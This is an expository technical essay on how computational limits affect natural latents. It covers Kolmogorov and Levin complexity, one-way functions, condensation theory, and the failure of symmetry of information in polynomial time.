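# How computational limits change which abstractions are natural

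## Latents, description length and limits on computing

Two agents can make the same predictions about the world and still describe it with different internal variables. Suppose Alice and Bob both watch someone roll a loaded die. Alice describes the die's bias with six probabilities, one for each face. Bob describes the weight and position of a lump of lead inside the die. If their starting beliefs correspond, they will bet identically on every roll, and no run of rolls will show which of them has the better description. It is then unclear whether they have any concept in common, or whether another observer of the die would have to share it.

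*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states this question mathematically. It is intended to cover humans and AI systems, people from different cultures, and successive scientific theories. Each agent has a world model, an internal description of the environment that it uses to predict observations. The observables, X1, X2 and so on, are the parts of the data that both agents see and predict, such as the individual rolls. A latent is a variable in a world model that the agent does not observe directly and that helps explain the observables. Alice's latent is the bias and Bob's is the lead. Alice's model M^A is a probability distribution over the observables X and her latent Λ^A, and Bob's model M^B is a distribution over X and his latent Λ^B. The two agree on the observables when P[X = x | M^A] = P[X = x | M^B] for every x. They may still disagree about other things they see.

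Useful abstractions tend to be latents that many observables have in common. For example, almost any small patch of a photograph of a bike shows the bike's colour, and distant parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell proved that certain latents, which they call natural, carry over from one agent's model to another's.

"Carry over" here means only that the theorems guarantee a function from one latent to the other. The weight and position of the lead fix the six probabilities, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. To compute this function, Bob would have to work out how a lopsided cube tumbles and settles, averaged over all the ways a hand might throw it. The theorems put no limit on how long this may take, but real agents have limited time and memory. Studying how those limits affect shared latents requires a way to measure descriptions, and then a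 way to include time in that measure.

### Entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and two-part codes

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a source. An outcome with probability p carries log(1/p) bits of information (logarithms here are to base 2), and the entropy of a random variable X is the average of this quantity:

H(X) = Σ P(x) log(1/P(x)).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per flip. A coin that lands heads one time in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits per flip, because the common outcome carries 0.15 bits and the rare one carries 3.3. No code can transmit the flips using fewer bits per flip, on average, than the entropy.

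Entropy is a property of the source, so it cannot distinguish two equally likely strings. Eight fair coin flips produce 11111111 as often as 10011101, though only the first has an obvious pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of a single string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, with no limit on running time. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but most strings do not. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple count of programs to show that fewer than one string in 2^c has a program at least c bits shorter than itself. If someone flips a fair coin 10,000 times, the chance that some program of 9,980 bits or fewer outputs the result is below one in a million. The choice of programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A more serious drawback is that no algorithm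 can compute K(x) for every x.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), measures what remains to be described once y is known: it counts the bits in the shortest program that produces x from the input y. If y is x written backwards, K(x|y) is a small constant, however patternless x may be. This is a natural measure of translation between two agents: a small K(x|y) means that a short program turns Bob's description y into Alice's description x. Again the program may run for as long as it likes. (K also obeys a rule called symmetry of information, which links the costs of describing a pair in either order and which time limits put in doubt.)

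Entropy and program length come together in the two-part code. One part describes a model H, a probability distribution over possible data, and the other describes the data x with the help of that model. The best code minimises the sum

L(H) + log(1/P(x|H)),

that is, model bits plus data bits. As an illustration, take a string of 1,000 bits that contains 100 ones in no particular order. A model of fair coin flips costs next to nothing to state but leaves 1,000 data bits. A model that says "each bit is a one with probability 0.1" needs about 10 bits to specify the frequency, and the data then take about 469 bits, for a total of about 479. One could also put the entire string into the model, at a cost of up to 1,000 model bits, and have no data bits left. The frequency of ones does the work of a latent here. It sits in the model and summarises what the many positions have in common, while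 the data bits hold what is peculiar to this string.

K(x) is never larger than such a total, up to a constant. In their survey *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) state the result for any source: K(x) is at most log(1/P(x)), rounded up, plus the length of the shortest program that samples from the source, plus a constant. They also warn that compressing a string this way may take a great deal of computation.

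### Two ways to count running time

Andrey Kolmogorov proposed a time-limited version of his complexity measure in the same 1965 paper that introduced the measure, according to *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023). Time-bounded complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. The limit t is fixed in advance, often as a function of the length of x, such as its cube. A conditional version, K^t(x|y), also gives the program y as input.

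Levin complexity, Kt(x), has almost the same notation and a different meaning. Nobody fixes a limit. Each program that outputs x gets a score, its length plus the logarithm of its running time, and Kt(x) is the lowest score:

Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log t⌉ : program p outputs x within t steps }.

The t in K^t(x) is a number that someone has to choose, while the t in Levin's Kt(x) is part of the name. The definitions imply that Kt(x) ≤ K^t(x) + ⌈log t⌉ for every t, and that neither measure can be less than K(x).

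Levin complexity counts running time as well as program length because a very short program that takes a million years to answer "is not very practical", as *Algorithmic Thermodynamics* (2010) puts it. But the penalty is mild, because it is the logarithm of the running time. At a billion steps per second, a million years adds only about 75 bits, so an output with low Levin complexity may still take too long to compute.

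Prime numbers show how much Kolmogorov complexity and Kt can differ. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, consider the problem of producing an n-bit prime without randomness. A fixed algorithm can do it by search, so its output p_n has Kolmogorov complexity on the order of log n, because the algorithm and n are enough to specify it. The fastest such algorithm they could cite took about 2^(n/2) steps, which gives Kt(p_n) an upper bound of roughly n/2, or about 500 bits for a 1,000-bit prime.

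The argument also works in reverse. If some sequence of n-bit primes had Levin complexity λ, one could construct such primes in about 2^λ steps by running all short programs side by side and giving the shorter ones more time. Levin complexity uses the logarithm of running time because, in a blind search through programs, one extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, which adds as much work as doubling the time spent on each.

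Unlike K, both measures are computable, since one can try every program and stop each at its limit. In practice, this would take far too long for all but very short strings.

### One-way functions and pseudorandom generators

Whether there are much better methods than blind search depends on an assumption from cryptography about one-way functions. A computation is fast, or polynomial-time, if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length. A one-way function is fast to compute, but no fast algorithm can invert it on more than a negligible share of inputs, meaning a share that shrinks faster than one over any power of the input length. To invert a function f, an algorithm receives only f(x) for a random x and must return some input that gives the same output, which need not be x.

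A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no fast test can tell from truly random bits. More exactly, the chance that any fast yes-or-no test answers yes on the generator's output differs only negligibly from the chance that it answers yes on random bits of the same length. Equivalently, no fast algorithm that has seen the output up to some point can guess the next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

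The random-number routine in JAX, a library for numerical computing, has the same structure. As Finzi and colleagues describe, it encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key, and outputs the encrypted numbers. Anyone with the key can reproduce the whole sequence at once.

No one has publicly proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems whose solutions are fast to check are not fast to solve. If P equalled NP, any function that is fast to compute would also be easy to invert, because one can check a proposed input by computing forwards. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported on 28 November 2026 that the P versus NP question still had no public answer, though most computer scientists believe that the two differ. Even a proof that they differ might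 not be enough to show that one-way functions exist, because P versus NP concerns the hardest instances of a problem, while a one-way function has to be hard to invert on typical ones.

Individual candidate one-way functions can fail. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics, so the general assumption that one-way functions exist still stands. But a function that has a fast inverter was never one-way, however long people failed to find the inverter, and data that looked random to everyone may have had structure that a feasible computation could have found.

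### Running, evaluating and finding a description

Suppose someone makes a 10,000-bit string x by encrypting the numbers from 1 to 79 with a cipher that has 128-bit blocks, using a random 128-bit seed as the key, and then cutting the result to length. If the code for this takes 2,000 bits, the code and the seed together form a 2,128-bit program that prints x almost instantly. K^t(x) is therefore at most 2,128 even for a small t, and if the program takes a million steps, Kt(x) is at most 2,148. The string is highly compressible by either measure.

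Someone without the seed cannot exploit this. There are 2^128 possible seeds, about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that tested a billion billion of them per second would need around ten trillion years to try them all, and for a good cipher nobody knows a method that does much better. The formal definitions concern what happens as seeds grow longer, so for one fixed size the claim rests on the best known attacks. A limit on computing can apply in any of three places, and the string is a case where it matters which.

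The limit on computing may apply to running a description. K^t restricts only this, and the 2,128-bit program runs well within the limit. The definition of K^t does not depend on how the program was found.

The computational limit may also apply to evaluating data under a model, that is, computing the probability the model assigns to a given string. Consider the model "pick a random seed and run the generator". It is quick to sample from, and its two-part code is short, with 2,000 model bits for the generator and 128 data bits for the seed. But computing the probability of a given string requires counting the seeds that produce it. Goldberg and colleagues point out that this is true of samplers in general, and that counting seeds by brute force takes exponential time.

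No shortcut can exist for a pseudorandom generator. At most 2^128 of the 2^10,000 possible strings have a seed, so a fast program for the probabilities would return zero on almost every random string and a positive number on every output of the generator. Such a program could quickly distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings, which by definition no fast test can do.

Finzi and colleagues guard against this by admitting only models that can both sample and evaluate within the time limit. If a generator turns k seed bits into n output bits, its output has an entropy of at most k, here 128. They prove that the best polynomial-time model of that output still needs almost n data bits, here close to 10,000. An observer limited to polynomial time can therefore do little better than treat the string as coin flips.

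Finally, the limit may apply to finding the description. The 2,128-bit program with the seed built in also serves as a model that gives this string probability 1 and all others probability 0. It is fast to run and also fast to evaluate, since evaluation only requires printing the string and comparing. An observer can't use it only because they can't find it.

| Model of the string | Model bits | Data bits | Fast to run? | Fast to evaluate? | Fast to find without the seed? |
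|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin flips | a few | 10,000 | yes | yes | yes |
| Generator with an unknown seed | 2,000 | 128 | yes | no | yes, if the generator is public; the 128 data bits, no |
| Generator with this seed built in | 2,128 | 0 | yes | yes | no |

Theorists study the problem of finding short programs through the yes-or-no question of whether some program of at most s bits outputs a given string x within t steps, known as MINKT. A proposed program is easy to check by running it, but if one-way functions exist, no fast algorithm answers the question correctly in every case. The 10,000-bit string suggests why. The generator's output always has a program of 2,128 bits and a random string almost never does, so a fast algorithm for MINKT would again distinguish the two.

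A learning agent has to produce a model, so a yes-or-no answer is not enough. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that a theory of efficient learning through compression needs an account of both time-limited descriptions and how hard they are to find or recognise.

### Which latents survive the limits

The seed is a latent. We can split the string into two halves of 5,000 bits and treat them as the observables. An agent with unlimited time can recover the seed from either half by trying every possibility, and will see that it accounts for both. To an agent with limited time, the halves look like unrelated runs of coin flips, and nothing in its model corresponds to a seed.

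Limits on computing time may also introduce latents. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing can simulate every cell, but a limited one does better by learning what kinds of moving objects form on the grid and how they behave.

The question for the theory of natural latents is therefore which latents agents still share when they must find, run and evaluate their descriptions in limited time, which disappear from their models, and which appear only because of the limits.

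## Why agents with unlimited computing must share latents

Wentworth and Lorell found two conditions, mediation and redundancy, that together guarantee that agents with unlimited computing share a latent. If Alice's latent satisfies both, it is a function of any latent that Bob could use to explain the same observables. If it satisfies only mediation, Bob might have a good explanation from which nobody could recover Alice's latent.

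### Mediation and redundancy

A toy source of text from *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) illustrates both conditions. A fair coin flip picks a topic, either animals or tools. Three more flips then pick three words, each from the topic's two options: cat or dog for animals, hammer or saw for tools. The three words are the observables, and the topic is a latent.

Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent given the latent:

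P[X = x | Λ = λ] = Π_j P[X_j = x_j | Λ = λ] for all x and λ.

The topic meets this condition. If someone already knows that the topic is animals, learning that the first word is "cat" doesn't help them guess the second.

Redundancy means that each observable determines the latent by itself, so for every j there is a function f_j such that Λ = f_j(X_j). The topic also meets this condition, because it can be identified from any one of the words. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

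Real latents usually satisfy these conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The redundancy error is the largest of the conditional entropies H(Λ|X_j), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The mediation error is the divergence

D_KL(P[X, Λ] || P[Λ] Π_j P[X_j|Λ]),

which is the average number of bits that a code would waste by treating the observables as independent given Λ. With two observables it equals I(X1; X2 | Λ), the information that X1 still carries about X2 for someone who knows Λ.

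Exact natural latents exist only in special cases. For two observables, Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists if and only if some f1(X1) always equals some f2(X2), and X1 and X2 are independent given that common value. Two fair coins that match 90% of the time have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of heads and tails can occur, so only constant functions always agree, and a constant leaves the coins dependent. Used as approximate latents, a constant has a mediation error of 0.53 bits and the first coin has a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, both large for coins that carry one bit each.

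### A mediator determines every redundant latent

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the observables X1 and X2, and a latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ determines Λ′, even if the two latents are otherwise unrelated. Intuitively, all the information X1 and X2 share has to pass through Λ, and Λ′ is part of that information.

In the exact case, redundancy means that Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Mediation means that X1 and X2 are independent given Λ, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are too. Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if each value of Λ determines the value of Λ′.

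Wentworth and Lorell prove the approximate version by manipulating diagrams. For two observables, the following derivation reaches the same bound directly from the definitions. Let ε_med be the mediation error of Λ, ε1 = H(Λ′|X1), and ε2 = H(Λ′|X2).

1. H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X1). The second term is at most ε1, since extra knowledge never increases entropy on average.
2. I(Λ′; X1 | Λ) ≤ I(X2, Λ′; X1 | Λ) = I(X2; X1 | Λ) + I(Λ′; X1 | Λ, X2).
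3. On the right of step 2, the first term is ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ′ | Λ, X2), which is at most ε2.

Together these give

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + ε1 + ε2.

The equalities use the chain rule for entropy, H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y|X), which holds exactly for any two random variables. The bound also holds for any correlation between Λ and Λ′, which is useful when they come from separate agents' models.

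Now suppose that Λ is natural. Because Λ is redundant, every mediator determines it, so Λ is the smallest mediator (minimality). Because Λ also mediates, it determines every redundant latent, so it is the largest redundant latent (maximality). If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two are isomorphic, meaning they carry the same information under different labels. In the approximate case, each has low entropy given the other.

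Wentworth and Lorell also give an intuitive reason, but not a proof, to expect real systems to use natural latents. A system that has to pass its predictions through a low-bandwidth channel would do well to send the smallest mediator, and a system that can't rely on any single input would do well to track what all the inputs have in common. The channel limits bandwidth rather than computing time.

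### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for heads and tails is the majority result. Then she does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are the observables X1 and X2.

The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. Let Λ′ be the median of the first batch. X1 determines Λ′ exactly, and X2 nearly always does, because the two batches have the same median unless the coin is close to fair. The remaining uncertainty, H(Λ′|X2), averages 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives about the same figure. Observing 1,000 flips locates the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a prior probability of about 0.06,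 and the uncertainty is then about one bit.

If we use 0.058 bits as the redundancy error for both batches, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This bound is looser than necessary because the first batch has no redundancy error, and keeping ε1 and ε2 separate halves it to 0.058 bits. Calculating H(Λ′|Λ) directly, with a normal approximation to the number of heads, gives about 0.041 bits, so both bounds are of the right order of magnitude.

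The median is not a natural latent, though, because it doesn't mediate. If the first batch has 990 heads, the second will probably have about as many, and you can't predict that from "mostly heads" alone. The bias itself is a better candidate, as with the loaded die. A single roll reveals little about a die's bias, so the bias badly fails redundancy over single rolls. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest grouping 1,000 rolls into two observables of 500 each, since either half gives nearly the same estimate. Even then, no batch determines the bias exactly, so the two halves share at best a rounded version of it.

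Bob's lump of lead mediates between batches of rolls, so it determines Alice's (rounded) bias. Her bias need not determine his lump, because different lumps could produce the same bias.

### What Alice can guarantee

In practice, Alice may not know what latent Bob uses. Wentworth and Lorell's translatability theorem covers this case. It assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the probabilities of X1 and X2, and that each agent's latent mediates between X1 and X2. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural.

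The "if" half is minimality. For the "only if" half, Alice's guarantee must hold for every mediator Bob might pick. He could pick X1, which is a mediator because X1 is fixed once we condition on it and is therefore independent of X2. Alice's latent must then be a function of X1. Bob could also pick X2, so her latent must be a function of both X1 and X2 separately, which is what redundancy means.

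In the three-word example, suppose the observables are the first two words and Alice's latent is the first word, which mediates between them. If Bob's latent is the second word, say "dog", he can work out that the topic is animals, but he cannot tell whether the first word was "cat" or "dog".

The "only if" half depends on Bob being free to use the raw data as his latent, which is an odd choice because raw data summarises nothing. If Bob could use only a narrower class of latents, Alice might get her guarantee under weaker conditions. So Wentworth and Lorell claim that their conditions are the most general only "absent further constraints".

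The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the data into X1 and X2 in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell note that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

### The same theorem for programs

A version of the theorem replaces probabilities with Kolmogorov complexity. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* introduces it with a story about a customer and a bartender who are both Solomonoff inductors, idealised predictors that consider every program that could have produced their data and favour the short ones. The customer points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those", and the bartender serves what the customer expected. The bartender can't have learned a whole category from one glass. If the customer sorted drinks by colour and the bartender sorted them by alcohol content, the bartender could easily have served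 the wrong drink.

Let the strings x1, …, xn describe individual drinks in full. A fixed machine TM takes a shared string Λ and a string φi of details, and outputs xi. The two conditions now concern length:

- Mediation: Λ, φ1, …, φn have a total length within ε bits of the shortest possible, subject to TM(Λ, φi) = xi for every i.
- Redundancy: for each i separately, Λ′ and some φ′i have a total length within ε′ bits of the shortest possible, subject to TM(Λ′, φ′i) = xi.

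Mediation charges for Λ once for the whole collection, while redundancy charges for Λ′ again with every string. It is easy to meet either condition alone. For mediation, put the entire collection into Λ and let φi be the number i. For redundancy, leave Λ′ empty. But Λ has to contain whatever several strings have in common, or the φs would repeat it, and Λ′ can't contain anything that some string lacks, or it would be dead weight in the description of that string. The theorem is that

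K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is the whole collection and O(…) means "at most a constant multiple of". A short program therefore turns Λ into Λ′.

The logarithmic term covers bookkeeping, such as recording where one string ends and the next begins. Indexing the strings also takes on the order of n log n bits. For descriptions millions of bits long, these errors are tiny compared with a rich latent. But they are much larger than a latent of only a few bits, like Carol's median, so the theorem is vacuous for such a latent.

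The proof depends on a chain rule for K:

K(x, y) = K(x) + K(y|x), up to an error of O(log K(x, y)).

This is symmetry of information in another form, since the left side treats x and y alike. K(x, y) is at most the right-hand side because we can describe the pair by joining a program for x to a program that makes y from x. It is harder to prove that K(x, y) is not much smaller than the right-hand side, so that no description of the pair is much shorter than describing one string and then the other. The standard proof of this lower bound needs an exhaustive search through programs.

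For two strings the argument goes as follows, with δ standing for any error of order ε + ε′ + log K(x).

1. *Mediation.* A shortest program for both strings, plus an index, already meets the constraint, so len(Λ) + len(φ1) + len(φ2) ≤ K(x1, x2) + δ. Since φi produces xi from Λ, K(xi|Λ) is at most len(φi) + δ. Hence K(Λ) + K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ) ≤ K(x1, x2) + δ. By the **easy half**, K(x1, x2) ≤ K(Λ) + K(x1, x2|Λ) + δ. Cancelling K(Λ) leaves K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ) ≤ K(x1, x2|Λ) + δ.
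2. *Redundancy.* Let p be the pair (Λ′, φ′i), a nearly shortest program for xi. By the **easy half**, K(xi, p) ≤ K(p) + K(xi|p) + δ ≤ K(xi) + δ. By the **hard half**, K(xi) + K(p|xi) ≤ K(xi, p) + δ. Together these give K(p|xi) ≤ δ, and since Λ′ is part of p, K(Λ′|xi) ≤ δ.
3. *The saving from Λ′.* Since xi yields Λ′ almost for free, the **easy half** gives K(Λ′, xi|Λ) ≤ K(xi|Λ) + δ. By the **hard half**, K(Λ′|Λ) + K(xi|Λ, Λ′) ≤ K(Λ′, xi|Λ) + δ. So K(xi|Λ, Λ′) ≤ K(xi|Λ) − K(Λ′|Λ) + δ.
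4. *The contradiction with a large K(Λ′|Λ).* Describe both strings from Λ by first giving Λ′ and then each string. By the **easy half**, K(x1, x2|Λ) ≤ K(Λ′|Λ) + K(x1|Λ, Λ′) + K(x2|Λ, Λ′) + δ. Step 3 reduces this to K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ) − K(Λ′|Λ) + δ. But step 1 rules out any real saving over K(x1|Λ) + K(x2|Λ), so K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ δ.

Steps 1 and 2 follow the proof in the post. Steps 3 and 4 are derived directly from their results. The post instead finishes by rearranging diagrams, using rules whose proofs also rely on the chain rule. Either way, the hard half is first needed in step 2, where one has to recover a shared latent from a single string.

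The post also sketches a program for the simplest case of such a recovery, which is finding a shortest program for a string X when given X. It runs all programs of length K(X) in parallel and returns the k-th one to halt with output X. A string has few shortest programs, so k is small and the sketched program takes only about log K(X) bits. No computable function of X bounds its running time.

Minimality, maximality and isomorphism follow as before. If a customer and a bartender each find a natural latent over a set of similar drinks, a short program translates between the two latents. When the bartender mixes a new drink using his latent and new details, the customer can compress it just as well as the earlier drinks, so it is what the customer expected.

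When a bar serves several kinds of drink, the argument must also show that the customer and bartender group the drinks the same way. Suppose that of eight drinks, numbers 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one natural latent, 3 and 4 share another, and 6 and 8 share a third, with nothing in common between the groups. The customer and bartender will then arrive at the same three groups, because each must put drinks together exactly when they share information.

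### How common such latents are

The theorem applies only where natural latents exist, and real data may seldom have them. For example, if one drink shares its colour with a second, and the second shares its glass with a third, no single latent is natural over all three. The post says there is "no guarantee that any natural latent exists at all", and a reply in the comments says that most sets of strings have none.

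In another comment on *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the theorem interesting and took it as a sign that natural latents are more than an artefact of working with Bayesian networks. Kosoy's main complaint was that the post has no rigorous examples, and the comment tentatively proposed a way to construct some. A complex program Λ that halts on every input is fed long random strings φ1, …, φn, and xi is its output on φi. With high probability, Λ should then be a natural latent over the outputs.

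For the construction to satisfy the definitions, each output must also retain both the program and the input, so that K(xi) is close to len(Λ) + len(φi). Redundancy fails, for example, if Λ contains 1,000 random bits that it never reads and only copies its input. Λ is then complex, but the outputs are pure noise and contain no trace of it. If Λ instead prints a fixed 1,000-bit random string followed by its input, Λ is natural over the outputs. This example shows that natural latents in this sense exist, but it is no evidence that they are common.

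The post's answer is that agents look for latents after taking their background knowledge into account. Formally, TM has access to a database of everything that customer and bartender both know. Two drinks have a great deal in common, such as how liquids behave and what glasses look like. Once all that is in the database, the drinks may have little left in common beyond their kind. But this leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the two inductors now have to agree on the background. The post's "best guess" is that natural latents organise most of the background as well. Kosoy thought the appeal to background knowledge needed more justification.

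Two further criticisms apply to the whole natural abstraction programme, which tries to show that very different minds will converge on the same concepts. First, Kosoy argued that categories depend partly on what an agent wants, because an agent pays attention to the features that affect its decisions. The two conditions do not represent preferences. Second, Demski (2025) observes in *Condensation* that splitting observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. The theorems take that split as given, so they show that agents that share some concepts must share others, but they do not explain how the agents came to share the first ones.

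### Condensation, a second route to agreement

Condensation, a theory of concepts that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025, allows many latents at once. Each latent has a scope, the set of observables it helps to reconstruct. Demski compares the latents to reference notebooks at an information desk. To answer a set of questions, a clerk fetches every notebook that bears on any of them. The aim is to keep the total text fetched small for every possible set of questions.

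The probabilistic theory gives each set of questions a conditioned score. The score is the sum of the entropies of all latents whose scope overlaps the set, each conditioned on the latents of wider scope. It can't be less than the joint entropy of the set's observables, and a condensation is perfect if it reaches that minimum for every set.

Suppose that in Kirchner's example, a one-bit latent holds the topic and has all three words as its scope, and each word has its own one-bit latent for the choice within the topic. To answer a question about the first two words, the clerk then reads 3 bits, which is the joint entropy of those words. If each word were stored separately, the clerk would read the topic twice, for a total of 4 bits.

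If two agents both have perfect condensations of the same observables, their concepts agree. For every scope, one model's latents at that scope and wider scopes determine the other model's latent at that scope. *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that any natural latent yields a simple condensation, with at most twice the error, and that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for condensations.

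Demski notes that some observables have no perfect condensation, even approximately, so existence is a problem here too. *Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) defines a looser condition that still implies a form of agreement, and illustrates it with observations built from rolls of several biased dice. Eisenstat would like examples that are "a bit less artificial". Kirchner points out that the theory also lacks a method for finding a good condensation.

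Condensation also relies on a chain rule. The score's lower bound comes from adding up conditional entropies, and *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* uses the chain rule for entropy in its proofs to connect low scores with Eisenstat's looser condition. That rule is an exact identity and involves no computation, and the theory, in Demski's words, "completely ignores computational cost". The score counts the text in the clerk's notebooks, but not the time the clerk takes to work out an answer from it.

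A version for programs would measure the notebooks in bits of code. Gillen's sketch in *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* does this, but it has trouble with a long string of bits that is 70% ones. Ideally, one latent would hold the 70% and each bit would have its own small latent. But a string can't be shorter than one bit, so the separate latents save nothing. Demski (2026), in *Condensation and Relevance*, describes the same flaw and notes that grouping many flips into each observable avoids it, much as grouping rolls does for the die. Eisenstat has announced a version based on Kolmogorov complexity. If its agreement theorem is proved along the same lines, the proof will need the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity instead of the one for entropy.

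## Symmetry of information and its failure under time limits

The agreement theorem for programs depends on the chain rule for Kolmogorov complexity, and above all on its hard half. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin found this rule independently, as Hirahara and colleagues recount. For any two strings x and y of n bits each,

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x|y), up to an error of O(log n).

When n is 1,000, log n is about 10, so the error is a small multiple of 10 bits.

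Since either string can come first, it follows that

K(y) − K(y|x) ≈ K(x) − K(x|y).

The left side is the number of bits that knowing x saves when describing y, and the right side is the number that knowing y saves when describing x. Symmetry of information is named for the equality of the two. Suppose x consists of 1,000 coin flips, and y repeats the first 400 of them and then adds 600 new flips. Either string takes about 1,000 bits to describe by itself and about 600 bits given the other, so knowing either one saves about 400 bits.

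### A proof by exhaustive search

A counting argument proves the hard half of the rule, that K(x, y) is not much less than K(y) + K(x|y).

Let k = K(x, y), and let A be the set of all pairs of n-bit strings that some program of at most k bits prints. There are fewer than 2^(k+1) such programs, so A has fewer than 2^(k+1) pairs. Call a string u a partner of y if the pair (u, y) is in A, and suppose that y has at least 2^m partners but fewer than 2^(m+1).

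1. *Describe x from y.* Run all programs of at most k bits in parallel and list the partners of y as they appear. Since x is one of them, its position on the list identifies it. The position takes at most m + 1 bits, so K(x|y) ≤ m + O(log n).
2. *Describe y.* Fewer than 2^(k−m+1) strings can have 2^m partners or more, because A is too small to hold them all. Run the same programs again and list each string when its 2^m-th partner appears. The position of y on this list takes at most k − m + 1 bits, so K(y) ≤ k − m + O(log n).
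3. *Add the two.* The m cancels, which leaves K(y) + K(x|y) ≤ k + O(log n).

The logarithmic terms account for the bits needed to give the programs the values of n, k and m. If k is 1,500 and m is 500, for example, describing x given y takes about 500 bits, and describing y takes about 1,000.

Both lists come from an exhaustive search. With k = 1,500 there are about 2^1,501 programs to run, and some never halt, so nobody can be sure that a list is complete. This doesn't matter for K, because a description only has to single out its string eventually. *Failure of Symmetry of Information for Randomized Computations* (Hu, Manor and Oliveira, 2026) gives the search as the reason the classical argument does not seem to extend to limited time. The paper adds that, according to Levin, Kolmogorov thought symmetry of information might be a good test case for showing that some tasks require exhaustive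 search.

The proof still works for exponential time limits, as long as the separate descriptions of y and x get a larger exponential limit than the description of the pair. If every program may take at most t steps, running all programs of up to k bits takes about 2^(k+1) × t steps. Here k is never much more than 2n, because a program can contain both strings. If t is 2^(3n), the search takes about 2^(5n) steps, which is more than t but still exponential in n.

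Polynomial memory is also enough. A machine can run the programs one after another, erasing its workspace each time. It needs a counter of only about 2n bits to track which program comes next, and another counter can stop programs that loop. It also doesn't need to store the list of partners, because it can go through the candidates u in alphabetical order, check for each whether any program prints (u, y), and keep a running count. This takes exponentially long, which is allowed because only memory is limited.

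The proof fails in polynomial time because it has to search 2^(2n) programs, which is more than any polynomial in n can cover. If one-way functions exist, no method can avoid this search, and the rule itself fails too. Without that assumption, the failed proof alone does not show that the rule is false, since a cleverer method might work.

### A pair of strings that breaks the rule

A one-way permutation is a one-way function that rearranges the n-bit strings, so every output comes from exactly one input. Let f be a one-way permutation on 1,000-bit strings, choose x by flipping 1,000 fair coins, and set y = f(x). Assume that every program can use the code for f without that code counting toward the program's length.

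Almost every such x takes about 1,000 bits to describe. So does y, because f only rearranges the 1,000-bit strings. Given x, a short program can compute y by running f. Given y, a short program with no time limit can find x by trying all 2^1,000 inputs until one produces y. A fast program cannot try that many inputs, and the obvious alternative is to include x in the program, which adds about 1,000 bits.

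| What the program prints | Bits, no time limit | Bits, polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| y | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| y, given x | 0 | 0 |
| x, given y | 0 | up to 1,000 |
| x and y together | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In polynomial time, describing x and then y takes 1,000 bits, while describing y and then x takes up to 2,000. The hard half of the rule can therefore fail by 1,000 bits. Knowing y may not shorten the description of x at all, even though knowing x shortens the description of y by 1,000 bits. Entropy does not capture this asymmetry. H(X|Y) is zero however long the inversion takes, because each output has only one input.

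The 1,000 bits in the table is an upper limit, reached only if no method beats blind guessing, which the definition of a one-way function doesn't guarantee. Suppose f scrambles the first 300 bits of x and copies the other 700. Nobody can make 2^300 guesses, so f may still be infeasible to invert, but 300 bits are now enough to describe x given y.

If f is a one-way permutation and y = f(x), then K^t(x|y) exceeds every fixed multiple of log n on typical inputs once n is large enough. To see why, suppose that for half of all inputs x, some fast program of at most k bits turns y into x. An attacker who sees only y can run a random program of at most k bits and recover x with probability at least 1 in 2^(k+2). If k were 3 log n, that would be 1 in 4n³, which is not negligible, so f would not be one-way. The same argument works for any other fixed multiple of log n.

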